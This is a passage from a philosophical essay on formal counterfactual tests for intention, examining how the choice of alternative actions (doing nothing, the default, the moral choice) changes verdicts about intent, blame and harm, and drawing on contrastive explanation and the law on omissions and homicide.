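| Tea; arson | Tea | Tea, house | Tea | Tea, house |
| Tea; tea, then arson | Tea | House | Tea, house | Tea, house |

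The first two rows have the same structure. One comparison gives a single effect, and the other gives that effect plus a second. The second effect belongs on the list in Daniel's case but not in the tea-maker's. Pooling drops it in both cases and collecting keeps it in both, so each method gets one case wrong. No rule based only on the minimal sets, without regard to which alternative produced them, can get both cases right. Comparing with doing nothing gives the right answer in all three rows.

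### Why this rather than that?

The comparison with arson does contain some truth. "She didn't want to lose her house" helps explain why she made tea rather than burning the house down, but not why she made tea rather than sitting still. On a *contrastive* view, we are always asking why someone did one thing rather than another, and the true answer depends on the alternative.

Philosophers of science developed this idea for explanation. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) identifies a why-question by its topic (the fact to be explained), its contrast-class (a set of alternatives that includes the topic), and a relevance relation (which determines what kind of answer the questioner wants). As *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) points out, hunger may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than give it back to Eve. But if he was hungry enough to eat the first thing she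 handed him, hunger doesn't explain why he ate the apple rather than a pear.

In these terms, a test for intention settles the relevance relation, because it is a test for motives, but leaves the contrast-class open. It also makes sense that some contrasts yield no intention. Van Fraassen imagines getting up at seven because the milkman's clatter wakes him. The noise is a cause of his getting up, but if someone asked for his motive, he would reply, "No reason, really." Daniel could say the same if we asked why he used one bank rather than an equally good one.

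The pattern also appears in claims about causes. Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* describes a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" brings it slowly to the station, and "express" brings it there quickly. Setting the switch to "local" causes the passengers to arrive if the alternative was "broken", but not if it was "express", since they would then have arrived either way.

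Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example where an intention varies in the same way. A man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take one that pays $1,000 and pleases his parents, or not work. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working costs him 1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Not working would be worth 5 if he got only the money anyway and 3 if he only impressed her anyway, but 8 if he did both, which is more than the first job is worth. Compared with the second job, which is worth 6, he intends only to impress her, because the second job would be worth 9 if he impressed her anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain that if everyone expected him to take the second job, we treat the money as given.

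We don't have to choose a single answer here. Peet's account of Ben and the poisonous gas is contrastive in the same way.

### Dropping the "rather than"

Work on reasons for action helps explain what goes wrong when we combine the results of separate comparisons. In *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, Snedegar imagines living twenty miles from campus and not wanting to arrive exhausted. The distance is a reason to drive rather than cycle, and also a reason to cycle rather than run. If we drop "rather than run" from the second claim, the distance is a reason to cycle. But the first claim seems to imply that it is *not* a reason to cycle, or even that it is a reason not to. Snedegar accepts that one fact can count both for and against an action when the agent has two different desires, but here the agent has only one, which is not to get worn out.

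He blames the inference from "this is a reason to do A rather than B" to "this is a reason to do A". The inference seems harmless because the first sentence makes us think of B, and the conclusion is true as long as B is the alternative we have in mind. The mistake is to carry the conclusion over to a conversation about other alternatives.

Collecting the results of the separate comparisons makes the same mistake, because it moves from "she made tea rather than burn the house down in order to have tea and keep the house" to "she made tea in order to keep the house". A contrastivist would instead label each result with the alternative used, so that keeping the house is one of her purposes only in the comparison with arson. This seems to diagnose the tea example correctly, but it means that the test no longer gives a single list of the agent's intentions.

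Philosophers who reject contrastivism can explain the example too. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question, properly understood, are equivalent. Snedegar cites it as an instance of a strategy that takes "rather than" to mean roughly "and not". The question is then why the agent made tea and did not burn her house down. Her wish to keep the house explains why she did not burn it down, and she would have had the same reason not to if she had not made tea. The strategy handles this example well, though Snedegar's cycling example is a problem for it as a general account of reasons.

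Contrastivists also have to explain why answers to different contrasts fit together. If you ought to do A rather than B, and B rather than C, it should follow that you ought to do A rather than C. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* reports that those who have addressed this problem appeal to something that stays the same across contrasts, such as a single ranking of the options. Snedegar (2014), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, explains this consistency by the idea that reasons involve promoting objectives. The test for intention already has such a common basis, because every comparison uses the same utilities, probabilities and causal model.

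### Courts don't ask "rather than what?"

An obvious objection to comparing with one alternative at a time is that people usually ask about intention without mentioning an alternative. A jury has to decide whether Louis intended to kill Sibella, not whether he intended to kill her rather than do something else. The Model Penal Code's definition of acting "purposely" doesn't include a contrast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with obligation: someone who knows that she ought to take the bus rather than drive her SUV may still want to know whether she ought to take the bus. A review of Snedegar's book *Contrastive Reasons* gives the example of a headache, which is a reason to spend the evening reading rather than clubbing, but not rather than knitting. On Snedegar's view, it is a mistake to ask whether the headache is a reason to read without naming an alternative,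 but a judge could hardly tell a jury the same about intent.

Contrastivists reply that context supplies the missing alternative. Snedegar notes that emphasis can do this. "You have a reason to buy some *milk*" suggests milk rather than juice, while "you have a reason to *buy* some milk" suggests buying it rather than stealing it. Linguists also have independent reasons to think that listeners interpret a sentence in light of the question the speakers are trying to answer, and that question can supply the alternatives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* makes a similar point about "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which seems to contain no contrast but can be rephrased to include one.

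The natural rephrasing is to ask why he ate the apple rather than not eating it, but this settles which alternative to compare with only when there are two options. With three, "not" could mean either of the others. The tea-maker could have "not made tea" by sitting still or by burning the house down. Schaffer observes that when we suppose something had not happened, we imagine whatever alternative is salient. If John had not kissed Mary, he might have shaken her hand or kissed someone else.

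Schaffer also admits he doesn't know how context supplies the contrasts for causal claims. One difficulty is that a causal claim needs two contrasts, one for the cause and one for the effect. Intention looks easier, since REF(*a*) is a single set of alternatives. But his other difficulty applies to intention too. When people wonder whether a king's death is connected to the soup he ate, they aren't asking what else he might have eaten. Likewise, a jury that asks whether Louis intended Sibella's death is considering two answers, yes and no, and neither is an alternative action.

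We also can't let the speaker choose which alternative to compare with. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that a contrastivist must say you are obliged to burn down your neighbour's house while she is at work if the only relevant alternative is to burn it down with her inside. Similarly, suppose Bob could have burned his garage with a neighbour asleep in it, and her death would be worth −50 to him. Burning it empty is worth 8 and burning it with her inside is worth −42. The only difference is whether she survives, so relative to this alternative he intended to affect her survival and not the payout. His lawyer could truthfully say that he burned the garage empty, rather than with her inside, in order to spare her, but that would not be a defence to insurance fraud.

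According to the encyclopedia, such alternatives are rarely relevant in ordinary conversation, at least until someone mentions them. That is reasonable, but a lawyer can always mention them, so a court needs a rule about which alternatives count. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, himself a contrastivist, argues that no way of determining the relevant alternatives is correct. He also argues that we should suspend judgment about claims that don't specify any, which a jury can't do because it has to return a verdict.

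It is better to reserve a special contrast for particular purposes, as the encyclopedia suggests for moral obligations. Law may offer a model, since Schaffer has argued, according to Weber and De Bal, that lawyers and judges should treat causation as contrastive. In a negligence case, for instance, it is natural to compare a speeding driver with one who kept to the limit. For intent, the corresponding contrasts would both be cases of doing nothing, with Louis leaving the bomb at home and Bob leaving the garage alone.

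## Why compare with doing nothing, and when does that fail?

Leaving the bomb at home and leaving the garage alone are both examples of the *null action*, or doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing with the null action wherever it is the natural *default action*, meaning what the agent would ordinarily do or what everyone expects. The null and default actions are usually the same, but a night nurse's default action, for example, is to do the rounds.

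The null action is a useful comparison because doing nothing normally leaves things as the agent found them, so any difference is something the performed action added. When Daniel's program 1 is compared with program 2, the clinics hardly count as a difference, because program 2 supports clinics too. Compared with doing nothing, all 5 schools and all 4 clinics are additions. This method also needs only one comparison for each set of effects, however many actions the agent could have taken. Rival programs, second banks and better plans that the agent overlooked can't change the result, because they aren't in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that people often just compare what they are doing with doing nothing, though they cite no experiments for this.

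Under Definition 4.4, however, not everything valuable an action adds has to count as intended. Suppose utility is a sum and the effects don't influence one another. Fixing some of the benefits then makes doing nothing at least as good as acting if the remaining benefits are worth no more than the utility lost by acting. If that loss is smaller than each benefit, we have to fix all the benefits, so all of them count as intended. Daniel loses 1 to overhead, which is less than the 5 he gets from the schools or the 4 he gets from the clinics, so he intends to affect both.

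If the overhead rises to 4.5, program 1 is worth 4.5, while doing nothing is worth 5 with the schools fixed and 4 with the clinics fixed. The schools are then sufficient on their own and the clinics aren't, so Daniel no longer counts as intending to support clinics, even though doing nothing is the only alternative. With an overhead of 5.5, either is sufficient on its own, and he intends both again. The verdict at 4.5 has some appeal, because he would have accepted that overhead for the schools alone but not for the clinics alone, so perhaps the clinics are a bonus. But the same verdict seemed wrong when program 2 was responsible for it, and anyone who objected to it then should be a little uneasy about it here.

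### Praise and blame

There is a parallel in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame, which takes in every alternative, and praise, which depends mainly on the default. The degree of blameworthiness of an action *a* for an outcome, relative to an alternative *a′*, is

δ × (*N* − extra cost of *a′*) / *N*.

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome was under *a* than under *a′*, or zero if it was no more likely. The extra cost is how much more *a′* would have cost the agent than *a* did, or zero if it would have cost no more. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost excuses the agent.

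Suppose a man could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. Tom was certain to die without the man's help and certain to live with it, so δ is 1. If *N* is 100 and the cost of dying is 95 (both numbers are invented), the man's blameworthiness is 0.05. If the cost of saving Tom were 5 instead, his blameworthiness would be 0.95.

To assign blame, we need to compare an action with alternatives other than doing nothing. If we used only the null action, we would compare standing by with itself, so the difference δ would be zero and nobody could ever deserve blame for standing by. For praise, allowing other alternatives creates a problem, because a man could then earn credit merely for not shooting Tom.

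Even for praise, other actions matter besides the default. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want to give more praise to someone who saves a life at great personal sacrifice, but not if a method requiring less sacrifice would have worked as well. A woman who swims across a freezing lake to reach Tom deserves less extra credit if there was a rowing boat beside her. Their formula therefore uses the alternative that requires the least sacrifice among those at least as effective.

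Agents earn praise only for what they intended, which is one reason to use the same default action when testing for praise and for intention. But the test for intention also has to detect intentions that deserve no praise, and some of these are intentions to keep something that already exists rather than to add something new.

### Saving George to spare the shoes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example of this kind. A man can save both Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. The authors don't specify the danger, so let us suppose all three are drowning, with Tom and Jim at the muddy end of the lake. Saving those two would ruin the man's new shoes. He assigns a value of 10 to each life saved, −10.5 to ruining the shoes, and −1 to the time and trouble of any rescue. Saving Tom and Jim is therefore worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5, saving George is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and doing nothing is worth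 0, so he saves George.

The table gives the value of each alternative with some effects fixed as they are when George is rescued. An effect is sufficient on its own if fixing it alone raises an alternative's value to at least 9.

| Effect fixed | Doing nothing | Saving Tom and Jim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.5 |
| George lives | 10 | 18.5 |
| The shoes stay clean | 0 | 19 |
| Tom and Jim die | 0 | −11.5 |

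If doing nothing is the only alternative, the man intends to affect only George's survival. If we add the rescue of Tom and Jim to the reference set, a guarantee of clean shoes would be enough to make him choose that rescue instead, because he would much rather save two people than one. He then intends both to save George and to keep his shoes clean. The result is the same if we leave doing nothing out of the set. He doesn't intend the deaths of Tom and Jim in any of these cases.

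The longer list is surely better. If he had valued the shoes at less than 10, he would have saved two people instead of one. A description of his motives that mentioned only George would leave out his concern for the shoes, which most of us would find the hardest thing about him to forgive.

### Effects that the alternatives share

Comparing with doing nothing can't reveal his interest in the shoes, because doing nothing keeps them clean too. This follows from a more general consequence of Definition 4.4. Suppose that some effect *X* has the same value under the performed action *a* as under every action in REF(*a*), whatever the causal setting, and that no other effect influences *X*. Then *X* belongs to no minimal set, and the agent doesn't intend to affect it.

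To see why, suppose a sufficient set contains *X*. With that set fixed, some reference action *a′* is at least as good as *a*. If we stop fixing *X* but keep the rest of the set fixed, *X* still has the same value under *a′* as under *a*, and fixing the other effects doesn't change it. Every possible result of *a′* therefore stays the same, and so does its expected utility. The smaller set is then also sufficient, so the set containing *X* was not minimal.

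The argument doesn't require utility to be a sum. It also explains two earlier verdicts. The man who took the job that impressed his girlfriend didn't intend to earn $1,000 when the alternative was another job that paid the same. Bob didn't intend to get the payout when the alternative was to burn the garage with his neighbour inside, since the insurer would have paid for that fire too.

Blame works similarly. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five of them will still die, and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. An agent who leaves the lever alone is not to blame for the five deaths, because he could not have prevented them. His degree of blameworthiness for the sixth death is 0.8 if pulling the lever has no downside.

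The condition that other effects don't influence *X* is important. Suppose Ann lights her stove, and a thermostat turns on the electric heating whenever the stove is out. The house will be warm either way. Warmth is worth 10 to her, the electricity would cost her 5, and the effort of lighting the stove is worth −1. Lighting it is therefore worth 9 and leaving it is worth 5. If we fix only the warmth, leaving the stove is still worth 5, because she still pays for the electricity. If we fix only the heating as off, the house is cold and leaving the stove is worth 0. If we fix both, leaving it is worth 10. The minimal set contains both, so Ann intends to affect whether the house is warm, even though it would have been warm anyway. This seems reasonable, since she wanted to be warm without paying for electricity.

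Ward and colleagues state a related result without this condition. They conclude that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy. This gives the right answer when they apply it to the recommender algorithm, which can't influence whether the user falls asleep. But Ann's stove appears to be a counterexample to the general statement. Both of her policies lead to the warmth, but their definition also makes the warmth and the heating being off a minimal pair, so she intentionally causes the warmth.

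The result about shared effects also explains why doing nothing was the right comparison for the woman who made tea. Her house stays standing whether she makes tea or sits still, so it can't count among her purposes. Formally, the man's shoes are in the same position as her house. We want to count the shoes as a purpose but not the house, because the man had reason to consider saving Tom and Jim and other people would have hoped he'd save them, while the woman had no reason to consider arson and nobody would have hoped for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the reference set to include what society regards as the moral choice, along with the default.

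Adding the moral choice, however, brings back the trouble with rival options. Suppose there is a film crew at George's end of the lake, and appearing on the news is worth 3 to the man, so that saving George is now worth 12. Doing nothing is worth 10 with George's survival fixed and 3 with the publicity fixed, so neither is sufficient alone, but it is worth 13 with both fixed. The man therefore intends both to save George and to get on the news. If the rescue of Tom and Jim is added as an alternative, it is worth 18.5 with George's survival fixed and 19 with the shoes fixed, so each is sufficient on its own. With the publicity fixed, it is worth only 11.5. The man now counts as intending to save George and to spare his shoes, but no longer to get on the news, so the test detects one discreditable motive but misses another.

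### When the agent does nothing

Sometimes people do nothing for a reason, as when a witness keeps quiet to protect a friend. Doing nothing is then the performed action, so it can't also be the comparison, because REF(*a*) never contains *a*. Removing it leaves the reference set empty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that condition (a) then fails for every set of effects, because there is no alternative that could become as good as the performed action.

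Relaxing the rule so that doing nothing can be compared with itself would not help. An action is always at least as good as itself, even with no effects fixed, so the empty set would be sufficient and condition (b) would rule out every other set. With or without this change, nobody would ever count as intending anything by doing nothing.

A variant of the lake example shows what happens with a better comparison. Suppose George is safe at home, so the man can only save Tom and Jim or do nothing. He also cares less about other people than before, so each life is worth only 5 to him. Ruining his shoes is still worth −10.5 and the effort of a rescue −1. Saving Tom and Jim is therefore worth 10 − 10.5 − 1 = −1.5, and doing nothing is worth 0, so he does nothing and they drown. The rescue is his only other option, so it has to be the reference set for doing nothing.

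| Effects fixed as they are if he does nothing | Value of saving Tom and Jim |
|---|---|
| None | −1.5 |
| The shoes stay clean | 9 |
| He makes no effort | −0.5 |
| One of the two dies | −6.5 |
| Both die | −11.5 |

The rescue would be at least as good as doing nothing only if the man's shoes stayed clean, so he intends to spare his shoes. He doesn't intend the deaths, because if Tom and Jim were certain to die anyway, he would have even less reason to get wet. He also doesn't intend to save himself the effort, since he would have gone in if the effort had been the only drawback.

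The test can also detect someone who does want a death. Suppose an heir watches his uncle drown. The inheritance is worth 100 to him, his uncle's life is worth nothing to him, and the effort of a rescue is worth −1. Doing nothing is therefore worth 100. If the death is going to happen anyway, attempting a rescue is worth 99, just less than doing nothing. If he is also spared the effort, it is worth 100. The death and the saved effort form a minimal pair, so the heir intends both. It is odd to list his wish to avoid exertion beside his wish for the money, but the test is right about the important point, which is that he intends to affect whether his uncle dies, while the man with the shoes doesn't intend to affect whether Tom and Jim die.

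The man with the shoes is still blameworthy. With *N* at 100 again, his degree of blameworthiness for each death is (100 − 11.5)/100 = 0.885, because he could have prevented both at a cost of 11.5.

### Omissions and duties to act

Whether the man has committed a crime depends first on whether the law required him to act. Under the American *Model Penal Code*, a person isn't liable for a mere omission unless the law defining the offence says so or "a duty to perform the omitted act is otherwise imposed by law". Hawaii has adopted this rule in nearly the same words. The commentary on the Hawaii State Legislature's *Penal liability based on an omission* gives the example of a parent's duty to feed and shelter an infant. A parent whose failure to do so causes the child's death may be guilty of murder if the omission was intentional and manslaughter if it was reckless. Germany's *Criminal Code*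 punishes failing to prevent a result only if the person was legally responsible for preventing it and the omission is equivalent to causing the result by a positive act. Even then, the court may reduce the penalty.

English law likewise recognises no general duty of care between citizens, according to *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors. But someone who creates a danger, and knows or ought to know that it has become life-threatening, will normally have a duty to take reasonable steps to save the other person. So if the man at the lake is a passing stranger, he has probably committed no crime by standing there. That conclusion doesn't hold if he is Tom and Jim's father and they are small children, or if he overturned their boat.

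A duty to act also determines which alternative to compare with. Describing an omission means saying what the person failed to do, and the law compares the omission with that act. This is clearest in the rules on causation. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that a failure to treat a patient can't count as a cause of death once the patient's condition has become irreversible. The patient would have died either way, so the omission shares that effect with the omitted act. The alternative must also have been available. The *Model Penal Code* requires that the person was physically capable of the omitted act, so a father who can't swim isn't liable for failing to swim.

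Suppose the father can swim and lets his children drown to save his shoes. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) explains that murder in England and Wales requires an intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm. Homicide can be by "unlawful act or omission". The father could say that he was thinking only of his shoes, and on the formal test this would be true, because he has no direct intent to kill. But the Crown Prosecution Service's *Homicide* tells prosecutors that intent differs from motive, and that they don't have to prove that the defendant wished for the death. If the father realised that the children were virtually certain to die, a jury may find that he intended their deaths. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, he acted knowingly but not purposely.

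Ashton's formal definition of oblique intent gives this result only with the right reference set. The definition applies to an agent who intends one outcome and is sufficiently sure that another outcome will accompany his action. If we compare the father's inaction with the rescue, he intends to keep his shoes clean, and the deaths are obliquely intended. If we compare it only with the null action, he intends nothing, so he has no oblique intent either, because there is no intended outcome for the deaths to accompany.

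The definition then counts too many outcomes as obliquely intended, because it depends only on how probable the second outcome is under the performed action, and not on whether it would have been less probable under another. If the model has a variable for whether a third child, far out of anyone's reach, drowns, then under this definition the father obliquely intends that death as well. The jury direction that Ashton quotes guards against this by requiring English juries to be sure that death or serious harm was a virtual certainty "as a result of the defendant's actions".

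The Law Commission has proposed dividing murder into two offences, with a mandatory life sentence for those who intended to kill but not for those who intended only serious injury. In the same consultation, it asked whether there should be a separate offence of culpably failing to seek medical help where someone dies as a result. Either change could give courts more reason to ask what a person hoped to achieve by not acting.

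The test should compare an agent's inaction with a rescue he could have made, even if he had no legal duty to make it. Suppose a stranger stands beside the father on the shore, equally able to swim, with the same beliefs and the same attachment to his shoes. If the reference set for an omission contained only what the agent had a duty to do, the father would correctly count as intending to spare his shoes, but the stranger's set would be empty and he would count as intending nothing. The father's duty gives us a reason to punish only him, but both men have the same motives for staying dry.

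## What keeps the choice of alternatives from being arbitrary?

Different cases have needed different reference sets. For Daniel, the right comparison was doing nothing. For the man who let Tom and Jim drown, the only possible comparison was a rescue, and for the man who saved George, we had to add the rescue of the other two. In each case we already had an opinion about what the person intended, and we could look for a set that matched it. This method doesn't help when people disagree about the intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that a free choice of REF(*a*) might seem to leave "room for rather ad hoc choices".

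The example of the two jobs shows how much can depend on the choice of alternatives. The man took the first job, which impressed his girlfriend and was worth 7 to him, instead of the second, which would have pleased his parents. A set of effects is therefore sufficient if fixing it raises the value of an alternative to at least 7.

| Effects fixed | Second job | Not working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
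| He earns $1,000 | 6 | 5 |
| His girlfriend is impressed | 9 | 3 |
| Both | 9 | 8 |

He intends both to earn the money and to impress her when the alternative is not working, but only to impress her when it is the second job. Putting both alternatives in the set doesn't make earning the money intended, because impressing her is still sufficient on its own. Suppose his parents accuse him of taking the job just to show off. They will compare it with the job they wanted him to take, he will compare it with staying at home, and the test will support each side.

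Suppose again that utility is a sum and that the effects don't influence one another. If each side were free to invent alternatives, either could get the verdict it wanted about an effect the agent valued. An accuser who wants to show that the agent intended the effect can imagine an action with all the same effects except that one. Fixing the effect makes the imagined action exactly as good as the real one, so the effect is a minimal set on its own. A defender can restrict the alternatives to actions that share the effect, and then it belongs to no minimal set.

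However the alternatives are chosen, an effect counts as intended only if the agent prefers it to what at least one action in the reference set would have produced instead. Otherwise we could remove the effect from any sufficient set without lowering the value of the alternative that made the set sufficient, so no set containing it would be minimal. Bob doesn't care about Alice's car, so no choice of alternatives can make its destruction count as intended. The choice matters for effects that the agent wanted, which may count as intended with one reference set but not with another.

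### Actions that suit some viewpoint

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer that the reference set should often consist of actions that are appropriate from various viewpoints. For someone who wants to keep costs down, the appropriate action is typically the default. For society, it is arguably the socially optimal action. Other reasonable viewpoints may add other actions.

This rule excludes some of the alternatives that caused trouble earlier, because there is no reasonable viewpoint from which Bob should have burned his garage with a neighbour inside, or the tea-maker should have burned down her house. The rule also leaves fewer sets of alternatives to choose from. If only three of an agent's nine alternatives suit some reasonable viewpoint, and the set must include all three, there is one possible set instead of 511.

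A case about harm shows why adding society's viewpoint can be important. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, imagines an agent facing 100 buttons. Button 0 causes a victim no pain, each higher number causes a little more, and button 99 causes terrible pain. Pressing nothing is slightly worse for the victim than pressing 99. All the buttons are equally easy to press, and the agent presses 99. Some accounts of harm compare an act with doing nothing, such as the one Immerman defends in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, on which you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Such accounts seem to imply that the agent did the victim no harm, but Norcross thinks he clearly did.

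We can adapt the case to intention with invented numbers. Suppose a sadist gains 1 for each level of the victim's pain, from 0 to 100, and another 5 if onlookers see him press a button and think he is helping. Pressing button 99 is worth 104 to him, doing nothing is worth 100 and pressing button 0 is worth 5. If we compare pressing 99 only with doing nothing, he intends to look helpful, because doing nothing would be worth 105 if he looked helpful anyway. But we also get the badly wrong result that this sadist doesn't intend to affect the victim's pain, because fixing the pain at 99 lowers the value of doing nothing to 99. If we add button 0, which is plainly the best choice for society, fixing the pain at 99 raises the value of pressing 0 to 104. He then intends both to look helpful and to affect the pain.

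The viewpoint rule doesn't always work so well. Suppose Daniel lives in a country that badly needs clinics, so that society values one clinic as much as four schools. Program 1, with 5 schools and 4 clinics, is worth 21 schools to society, and program 2, with 2 schools and 5 clinics, is worth 22. Program 2 is now the socially optimal choice, so the reference set now includes it along with doing nothing. By the rule, Daniel again intends to support only the schools and not the four clinics, even though his own values haven't changed.

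Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the appropriate action from a given viewpoint may not be obvious, and that people may disagree about the right model. They also say that ideas of what is normal can influence the choice.

### What is normal?

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, use normality to explain disagreements about causes. For example, a homeowner goes on holiday during hot, dry weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if it had rained or if the neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, while others also count the neighbour's failure to water. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that the two groups agree about what depends on what but disagree about what is normal. Under their definition, an alternative can show that something was a cause only if that alternative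 is at least as normal as what actually happened.

We could borrow this idea and admit an action to REF(*a*) only if it is at least as normal as *a*. Arson is less normal than making tea, so the rule excludes it. If everyone expected the man to take the second job and would have been surprised if he hadn't worked at all, only the second job remains, which gives the verdict Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want in that version of the story. But program 2 is at least as normal as program 1, so the rule doesn't help Daniel. It also fails when people do the most normal thing they could. If a night nurse does her rounds and anything else would be less normal, her reference set is empty, so by this test she intends nothing by doing them.

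As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen according to morality, the law or an institution's policy. Suppose an official takes a bribe in a department where nearly everyone does. Refusing is less usual than accepting, so a rule based on what is usual would exclude refusing as an alternative, and the test would not find that he intended to get the money. A rule based on what ought to happen is better for judging wrongdoers.

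Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which norms should count, but they deny that every choice is acceptable. They say that a lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm would have to give arguments for her choice of defaults. This is a modest safeguard, because a lawyer can usually find some argument for the defaults she prefers.

Work on harm gives a better idea of what the arguments could be about. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, count an event as harming someone only if it causes an outcome worse for that person than a default level of utility. In one of their examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In another, he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. Yet in the United States the waiter seems to suffer harm, because he depends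 on tips and almost always gets one, while Robin only misses a benefit. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs at the start of every season, he could complain too.

In these examples, the default depends on facts that existed before anyone had a reason to argue about it, such as past practice and what people had come to rely on. We could ask for the same kind of evidence about the two jobs. If the man had already told his parents he would take the second job, that would be a good reason to compare with it, but their hope alone would not be.

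In a less reassuring example, an automated system for reading brain scans misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, so we should compare only with outcomes that were possible under that policy. Each side proposes the default that suits it, and both defaults are plausible. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing between them and regard this flexibility as an advantage of their account. Yet they object that a rival account, in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), gives the modeller extra freedom to tailor the results through its choice of causal paths.

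A default level of utility can't replace alternative actions in a test for intention, because we have to work out how good another action would have been if some effect had happened anyway, and we can't do that with only a number. For measuring harm, a default utility does have one advantage over the default *action* that Richens and colleagues use. If a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has performed the default action, so comparing with that action can't show any harm, but comparing with a fixed level of utility can. Even for harm, though, a default utility doesn't remove the need for alternative actions. *Counterfactual harm* argues that the stricter of Beckers and colleagues' two definitions amounts to taking the greatest harm over all possible default actions and then applying a cut-off.

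Norcross thinks the standard for harm depends on what the people in a conversation can reasonably expect of the agent. Two speakers may have different expectations, just as two people may disagree about whether a basketball player is tall because one is comparing him with Canadian men and the other with professional players. Norcross doesn't think this is a serious problem, because on his view harm has no fundamental role in morality. He thinks that once we know every option and its consequences, we know all we need to know about the choice to press button 99. But intention can decide whether a defendant is guilty of murder, so a court can't dismiss a disagreement about it.

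### Further constraints

Some other constraints would make it harder to choose a reference set for the sake of its verdict:

- The agent could have performed every action in the set and knew this.
- Whoever chooses the set follows a rule that ignores the effect under test.
- Similar cases get similar sets.
- Every verdict comes with the set that produced it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition already requires that the agent could have performed the alternative actions, because REF(*a*) contains only possible values of the action variable. We can derive the other requirements from the test's purpose.

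The test is supposed to find the agent's own reasons, so it has to use the agent's own beliefs. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known story in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

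Ignorance of an alternative should matter in the same way. Suppose the man at the lake could have used a rowing boat behind a shed to save Tom and Jim without ruining his shoes. That would have been worth 20 − 1 = 19 to him, compared with 9 for saving George. If we put using the boat in the reference set, the empty set is sufficient, which would mean he didn't intend anything by saving George. This is absurd if he never saw the boat.

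When judging blame rather than intention, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that a person should have had. They don't want to judge a drunk driver by his own low estimate of the chance of an accident, or a doctor by beliefs she held only because she was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug. By the same reasoning, a boat that the man ought to have noticed could count when we decide how much to blame him, but not when we ask what he intended.

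People can also disagree about which actions were possible. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. Its designers assumed that a driver needs 10 seconds to react, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, who is injured. The manufacturer says the only other option was to do nothing and cause a worse crash. The driver says the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved round the obstacle. Beckers and colleagues use their definition only to identify this disagreement, not to resolve it. To work out what the car's control system intended, we could at least look up whether alerting the driver was among the actions it could select.

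### Ignoring the effect under test

The notation REF(*a*) suggests that the reference set can depend on the action but not on the effect we are asking about. One way to ensure this is to choose the set by some general property. *Towards Responsible AI*, for example, allows its test of intention to be restricted to policies with properties such as fairness.

However, if we choose the set without regard to an effect, we may be unable to detect an intention to bring that effect about. For example, if we compare saving George only with doing nothing, we can't detect the man's concern for his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner seem to choose their set with this in mind. They first say they would like the verdict to include the shoes, and then show that adding the rescue of Tom and Jim to the set produces that verdict.

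One possible reply is that a general rule would have led to the same set of alternatives. Rescuing Tom and Jim is the moral choice because it saves two lives, whatever happens to anyone's shoes. But this reply doesn't work when the effect being tested is what makes an action right or wrong. For Louis, leaving the bomb at home is the moral choice because then nobody dies.

So requiring the rule to ignore the effect completely is too strict. The rule should be allowed to depend on how the actions differ, but not on how much the agent wanted a particular effect or on what the verdict would be. Choosing an alternative because of its effects needn't be unfair to the accused. We compared the man's letting Tom and Jim drown with a rescue because a rescue would have saved them, and by the test he still didn't intend their deaths.

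When an effect is the same under every action in the set, we should usually say that the comparison can't settle whether the agent intended it, not that he didn't. This makes little difference to a defendant, since the prosecution has to prove intent. But it would stop someone defending the agent from choosing a set in which the effect doesn't vary and then presenting the result as evidence of innocence.

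### Like cases and labelled verdicts

If similar cases must be treated alike, a court can't compare one arsonist's act with leaving the garage alone and another's with burning it while someone is inside. This requirement also makes lawyers more careful, because a rule that helps one client may hurt the next. The golf clubs and tip cases have the same equations and utilities but need different defaults, so for cases to count as similar, people's expectations must be similar too.

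Stating the reference set is the easiest constraint to follow. We would say that the man took the first job to impress his girlfriend when the alternative is the second job, and also for the money when the alternative is not working. On this contrastive reading, both sides of the family argument can be right.

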